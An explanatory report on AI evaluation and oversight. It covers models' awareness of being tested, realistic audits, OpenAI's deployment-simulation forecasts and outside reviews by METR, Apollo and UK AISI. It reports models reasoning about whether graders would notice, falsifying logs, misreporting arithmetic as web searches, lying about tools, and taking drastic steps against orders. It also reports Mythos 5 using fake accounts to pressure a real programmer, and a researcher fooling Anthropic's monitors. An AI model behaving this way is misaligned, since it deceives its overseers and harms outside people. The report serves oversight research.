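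OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, studies metagaming, a model's habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. In one example, a model instructed not to use code for a calculation considered whether anyone would notice if it did.

Metagaming, a model's reasoning about how it is being tested or graded, can develop without any safety training. During one stretch of training that rewarded OpenAI's o3 for solving problems, the model became more likely to mention that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also increased on ordinary engineering tasks.

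In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. A developer that reports less visible awareness of being tested therefore hasn't necessarily made its tests more reliable.

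### Does awareness change the results?

Recognising a test affects a model's safety score only if the model then behaves differently. Models often refuse more when their reasoning mentions a test, but recognising the test may not cause the refusal. A crude request for a bomb recipe, for example, looks like a test and is also easy to refuse, so a model might refuse it even without suspecting a test.

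Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior by inserting or removing thoughts about testing, or by steering, which means changing the model's internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews such experiments and finds the evidence mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a benchmark of national-security and public-safety risks. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only limited effects in open-weight reasoning models.

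The effect may also depend on the type of misbehavior. A summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

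Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. When Nayan and colleagues presented harmful requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points on average. A model may be more willing to help if it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to a model's belief that a prompt is testing its ability. A model that suspects a safety test may refuse the same request. Averaging results across the two kinds of awareness could therefore hide an effect of each.

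A safety score can also be too high even when the model shows no sign of recognizing the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer, although their reasoning never mentioned a test. Ordinary training might have a similar effect, because real descriptions of safety tests are common on the internet.

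Developers have responded in different ways to models' awareness of being tested. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios that tempted a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behavior. The decision was reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed it, but it left outsiders with less information about the model.

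Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 verbalizes awareness much more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behavior so far. OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, and acknowledged in the change log that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### More realistic tests

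One way to reduce evaluation awareness is to make tests look more like real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues, who include researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, worked on Petri, a testing tool that both developers and outsiders use. In a Petri audit, one AI model plays the user and makes up the responses of any software involved, while the model under test tries to do its assigned task.

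In their method, the auditing model drafts four versions of each message. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and suggests how to make it more realistic, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds, the same copy picks the version that looks most like real use. To measure realism, the researchers gave the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real conversation, and asked which looked more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit 50% of the time.

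| Model under test | Picks the ordinary audit | Picks the improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improvement is real but far from complete, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It may also be smaller than it looks, because the model that judged the finished audit had helped choose its messages. In coding tests, the researchers also ran the tested model inside real agent software such as Claude Code. With this change, Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 21% of the time, up from 9%, but GPT-5.5 still picked it only 3% of the time.

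Realism also changed which failures the audits found. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to ignore it and had nobody to consult. The realistic audits never put it in that position, and its misbehavior score fell. Sonnet 4.6 scored worse in the realistic audits. It had refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary ones, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Unrealistic tests can therefore overstate or understate misbehavior, depending on the model.

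Realistic audits take a lot of computing, and they drift from the behavior the tester wanted to study. Longer ordinary audits that used a similar amount of computing uncovered more misbehavior. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore recommend longer ordinary audits for finding as many failures as possible, and realistic audits when a tester worries that the model is gaming the test.

### Replaying real conversations

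OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, tests an unreleased model on a large random sample of real conversations rather than invented scenarios. For example, if a ChatGPT user spent three messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2, OpenAI removes identifying details, deletes GPT-5.2's answer to the third message and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new one.

A grader, which is another OpenAI model with fixed instructions, then checks each new answer for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. An automated audit also searches for new kinds of failure. If the grader finds 20 cases of harassment in 100,000 answers, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same grader on real answers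 and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They made forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, but worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the launch. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the launch but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results below come from the revised forecasts, which were blinded but not made before release.

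The replayed conversations did look like real use to the model. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways with GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
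| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76% |

The figures near 100% don't show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in all those tests. It often recognised them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". It never mentioned an alignment test during the coding and mathematics benchmarks. The alignment tests are more worrying, because awareness was more common in them and more often seemed to influence the model's decisions.

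### How accurate were the forecasts?

In OpenAI's most prominent result, the replay correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common from one model to the next 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. These percentages cover only the 13 cases, across three releases, in which a failure's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues list each case, so readers can compare the two methods case by case.

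| Changes included | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times, all three releases | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same, all releases, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, however small | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

None of the models failed any hard prompt about extremism, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change three times, and OpenAI counted each as a miss. This is fair, since the test gave no warning, but harder prompts might have fixed the problem. Apart from extremism, the two methods disagreed on only two of the large changes. The replay got both right, which is encouraging, but two cases are far too few to establish how much better it is.

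Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
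|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly warned of a threefold increase. The last three forecasts were lower than GPT-5.2's actual rates, which suggested improvement, but all three failures became more common. OpenAI had raised emotional reliance as a concern after the GPT-4o episode.

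A forecast should also beat the simplest alternative of assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. OpenAI predicted that the replay would beat this baseline, but it did not. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 failures, though its average score was slightly worse. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, both methods were off by a median factor of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. Almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out to about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

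OpenAI points out that the replay did better on the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate than a forecast of no change on eight of those, but on only three of the other nine. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on failures selected for large changes.

The replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting rates is also uncertain. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI converted the test scores into expected real rates using data from earlier models. The replay was more accurate for six of nine failures, with a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But OpenAI had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmation. The p-value for the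 forecasts OpenAI registered before the launch was 0.13.

### Calculator hacking and simulated tools

OpenAI has tested models by replaying old conversations with them and auditing the results automatically. The method's best discovery and worst forecast both involved calculator hacking, in which a model passes off arithmetic as a web search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit found it when OpenAI later ran this test on that model, so the method could have caught it before release. This is only one example, though, and the behavior was fairly common.

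For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. OpenAI estimates that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. It suspects the problem was the software that generated the answers, which differed from ChatGPT's. OpenAI has since fixed that software.

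Tool use is a more lasting problem for these tests. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict, so a second model simulates the tools' responses.

OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. A third model saw the real and simulated versions of each task and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that date, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The third model's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

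The simulated tasks look real to a model, but that doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 produced failure rates close to the real ones, which is stronger evidence of accuracy. OpenAI then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't report whether it did. OpenAI has kept using the method on coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

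### Limits of a developer's own forecasts

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only some of the ways people use OpenAI's products. OpenAI left out business accounts, the API, its Codex coding agent, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. It also left out users who don't let it use their data to improve its models. People may be more likely to choose a temporary chat or withhold their data when a subject is sensitive, so the sample could underrepresent the conversations in which failures do the most harm.

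Replaying a single answer also misses problems that build up over a conversation. In early experiments, OpenAI simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement. The method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace deliberate attempts to provoke severe failures.

OpenAI used the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade both the forecasts and the real answers. If it missed half of all harassment in both, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate was twice as high. The comparison therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict its grader's count, which reflects real harm only if the grader is accurate. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but outsiders can't check them on private conversations.

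OpenAI also chose the failures, ran the simulation and scored the result. It published much unflattering information, including the failed prediction about the simple baseline. Williams and colleagues corrected a copying error that had favoured their method. This openness makes deliberate manipulation less likely, but it can't replace an outside check.

In July 2026, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5 and harmful mental-health responses about 40% less often. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a median error of 1.2 times, but this comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, so it measures how realistic the simulation is, not how accurate the forecasts are. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method, but it said it would make such checks a priority in future.

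### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

The data had obvious weaknesses. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The forecasts were still informative. For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

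Some forecasts were much worse than these averages. Across the five models that Sheahan and Carroll tested, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. WildChat contains few agent tasks, so evaluators need a different dataset to forecast how agents will behave.

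When the grader could not see the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, presumably because a grader needs to see the model's doubts to know that it hid them.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies, this time using GPT-5.4 to flag anything it classed as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, their ranking and Petri's had a correlation of 0.973. The agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists of everyday chats and Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios. Both may mostly measure the general quality that also seemed to dominate the *Pressure Reveals Character* results. If so, Petri's overall score is a weaker measure of rare, dangerous behavior than its scenarios suggest.

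An OpenAI model graded competitors' models here, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it might favour models from its own family. They repeated the comparison with a different judge and got almost the same ranking, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, so the repeat would not have revealed a bias shared by both judges. An outside group could use another company's model or human graders instead.

OpenAI's study is encouraging for independent evaluators, who can use a public dataset to make rough forecasts of ordinary chatbot failures and compare companies on the same conversations. To forecast behavior before a release, they also need early access to the model, which should run with the same instructions and safeguards as the public product, as it did in the study. Checking the forecast would still require the developer's records, but a double-blind system like the one Google piloted might let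 outsiders run their own graders on private conversations without exposing users' messages.

No other developer seems to have published numerical forecasts of failures and then scored them against its own traffic, and neither does any outside group. WildChat, which came from users of older OpenAI models, has proved useful only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic or Google could repeat the study with their own records and publish only the overall rates, as OpenAI did.

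### The same model in different products

Even an excellent test of a model may not predict how a product built on it will behave. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the argument as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behavior users encounter, M is the model, S is the surrounding software and instructions, and C is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises the system. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other has the model ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines first. Testing the model alone cannot show which service is safer, because both use the same model.

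Vishwarupe and colleagues tested part of this claim by giving three models four different sets of instructions. Trained coders who didn't know which instructions a model had received rated, from 0 to 2, how much each answer helped the user check it. Instructions that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four sets. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard will help one model as much as it helped another.

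One objection is that tests of models are cheap, repeatable and comparable across companies, whereas every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparison matters, and propose testing models in a few standard setups. Another objection is that companies already monitor their products directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks show whether a product serves its owner, not whether users can catch its mistakes. The GPT-4o episode supports this reply, since users' approval of the update helped persuade OpenAI to release it.

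The formula shows that a model's test score can't predict how every product will behave, but the score is still useful as a forecast if it is right more often than the alternatives. If most products use similar instructions, a safer model will usually make a safer product. How often this holds has to be measured, and the 63.9% accuracy from old public chats suggests that some of a model's tendencies carry over to new users.

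Deployment simulation partly answers the objection, because it tests a model on a real product's conversations and tries to reproduce that product's software. But OpenAI's published forecasts apply to ChatGPT and exclude API traffic, where other companies supply their own instructions and users. A hospital with its own assistant would learn more by replaying its own past conversations before switching to a new model. It would need permission to use those records and clinicians to check a sample of the grades, but it wouldn't need OpenAI's private data.

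## Outside reviews of developers' safety claims

Besides test scores, developers base their safety claims on their monitoring, their security and what they know about a model's training. Most of this other evidence is private, so an outsider who wants to check a safety claim has to ask the developer for it, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark like GPQA Diamond.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims repeatedly since October 2025. That month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said its practices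 would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic staff were already using heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" because its models had attacked real computer systems during tests.

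In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models probably can't do much harm without anyone noticing, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Some of the supporting claims are modest. For example, Anthropic calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training process produced such hidden misalignment.

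METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20. The reviewers described it as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

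The reasons for a conclusion matter because they affect whether it will hold for more capable models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, and a reviewer thinks the chance is 25%. Both think that the model, if misaligned, would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer's estimate of the overall risk is then 1 in 100,000 and the reviewer's is 1 in 4,000, so both might call the risk low. If the next model, when misaligned, would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the estimates become 1 in 200 and 1 in 8. METR's agreement in October therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models.

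METR had a lower opinion of the safeguards partly because it had better access. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and they led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also had direct experience of the monitoring. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. That fits its later view that the models' limited ability was doing more than the safeguards to keep the risk low.

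Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all their conclusions.

By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was letting six METR staff use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over their risk analysis. These terms did not apply to the October review, which METR had agreed to under the old ones.

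### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

In another section of its risk report, Anthropic considers whether AI is speeding up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. Its warning threshold is double the rate of progress from before AI began accelerating research.

METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR considered a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence. Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response, and METR (2026) updated its review to cover them.

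In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

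METR then made its own assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

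Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the resulting estimates with the others.

| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| One indicator in the private report, as calculated by METR | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
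| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's own speed with the best internal model, from informal polls | About 12 times |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. The poll measures something different from the other rows, because an employee who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

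These data can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the uncertainty around 1.9 roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The answer may also depend on whether the threshold counts the whole speedup or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase in speed, so if the overall pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8.

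In its formal review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had privately thought much the same about its overall speed. The largest gap was therefore between Anthropic's private and public accounts, and outsiders learned of it only because METR had read both.

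### The redacted evidence

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

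METR listed what it could not discuss, so readers know what the review leaves out. But they can't judge how well METR interpreted the evidence, and this matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR had also planned to assess how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the public can't check it.

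METR's earlier work shows that redactions need not be so extensive. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted there, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The subject matter may explain the difference, since a rival could probably gain more from knowing how Anthropic speeds up its research than how it monitors its agents.

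METR also disclosed possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. Anthropic did not concede that its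 July models had triggered the warning.

### Tests by a rival

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards switched off. These were therefore third-party evaluations that used developer-built tests. The companies published their results simultaneously in August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Neither company found a severely misaligned model. According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic's report on its tests, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. The other three OpenAI models were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint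 alignment tests* (2025) reports that this help included detailed instructions for making drugs.

These results added to what OpenAI had published, since it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a new model's safety tests. Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, which OpenAI had not made a required test before it released the flattering GPT-4o update that April.

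OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models also produced new information. When tested for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Claude would therefore rank higher if only false answers counted, but might not if refusals also counted against it.

Little of what the companies learned about each other came from private access, since the tested models were already public. More came from the different tests each company had written. A rival is a useful reviewer because it has different tests, the skill and computing power to test a leading model, and a commercial motive to look hard for faults.

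The same motive could lead a rival to exaggerate. When two companies publish reviews of each other's models at the same time, however, each may go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment. Rivals may also share blind spots if they train and test their models in similar ways. Anthropic published a result that placed o3 above its own Opus 4, which is good evidence against crude favouritism. It is weaker evidence of independence, since both companies benefit if the public believes that AI developers can check each other.

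Neither company presented the tests as forecasts. OpenAI said it was looking for the kinds of bad behavior a model might show, not fully assessing threats, and Anthropic called the science of such tests far from mature. By the time the companies published the results, GPT-5 had replaced the tested models as ChatGPT's default.

### The British institute's test of Mythos 5

Government testers can find behavior that a developer has missed, partly because they set up their tests differently. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute ran the model without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks and deliberately gave it internet access, which was normal for the institute's cyber tests at the time.

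Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the simulated network and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code. UK AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That range applies only to this kind of task with the safeguards off, so it is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary use.

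The institute reported the incidents on August 4. Anthropic then did its own investigation of the model's behavior and published its findings in October alongside a separate report from the institute. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised the test.

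This disagreement is about how to interpret similar results, and more runs of the same test would not resolve it. If training improved the models, customers should also see the benefit after release, but they may not if the models only recognised the test.

### Early versions and short tests

An outside tester and a developer can also disagree because they tested different versions of a model. In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said that Apollo's findings largely matched its own. It also said that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic believed that further training had largely fixed this before the release. Apollo's warning was accurate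 about the version it tested, but it was not a forecast of how the released version would behave.

Apollo's outside test of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's own testing. Apollo first received a version of the model less than two weeks before the release. It found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much without lengthy new experiments and declined to give a formal assessment, so its work shouldn't be counted as a second clean result. Anthropic's conclusion rested on more evidence because it had much longer access, although it also faced the problem of models recognising tests.

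METR had a similar difficulty in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It wanted to measure how long the model could work on software tasks by itself, but could not produce a reliable figure.

Delays can also make a review out of date. In October 2026 METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, but they had examined the system as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified the fixes.

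### An incident that neither side knew about

Agreement between a developer and a reviewer is weak evidence when both rely on the same incomplete records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

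Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that followed, in which software scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. That search found no further cases as serious as the four.

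The fourth incident happened in January 2026. In February Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and in March METR (2026) reviewed it with access to the unredacted version. They disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment tests were to detect a misaligned model. Neither organization knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into a real system.

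The incident was relevant evidence about how the model behaved and how well Anthropic monitored it, and discussing the February report could not have revealed the incident. It doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion, which was about catastrophes, and the model had been told it was in a simulation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside reviewers should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence. Cotra says the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove cleanly. If reviewers publish their evidence, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge which reviewers are competent. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring reviewers who are too friendly to them.

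Publishing evidence would not by itself make the claims easier to test against later behavior. Readers can measure the error in OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking because OpenAI published both the forecast and the actual rate. A rating of "low" for a catastrophe that has never happened cannot be checked this way, even if the developer and every reviewer agree on it.

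## Rules that make an evaluator independent

A skilled and honest evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR took no money from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment, but Anthropic decided what METR could see and redacted much of the evidence. Developers and evaluators usually settle these terms in private contracts. An evaluator's independence depends mostly on who chooses it, who pays it, what it may examine, who controls publication and who checks its work.

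### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the extensive expert work that Epoch AI needed to build FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could therefore study most of the test in advance.

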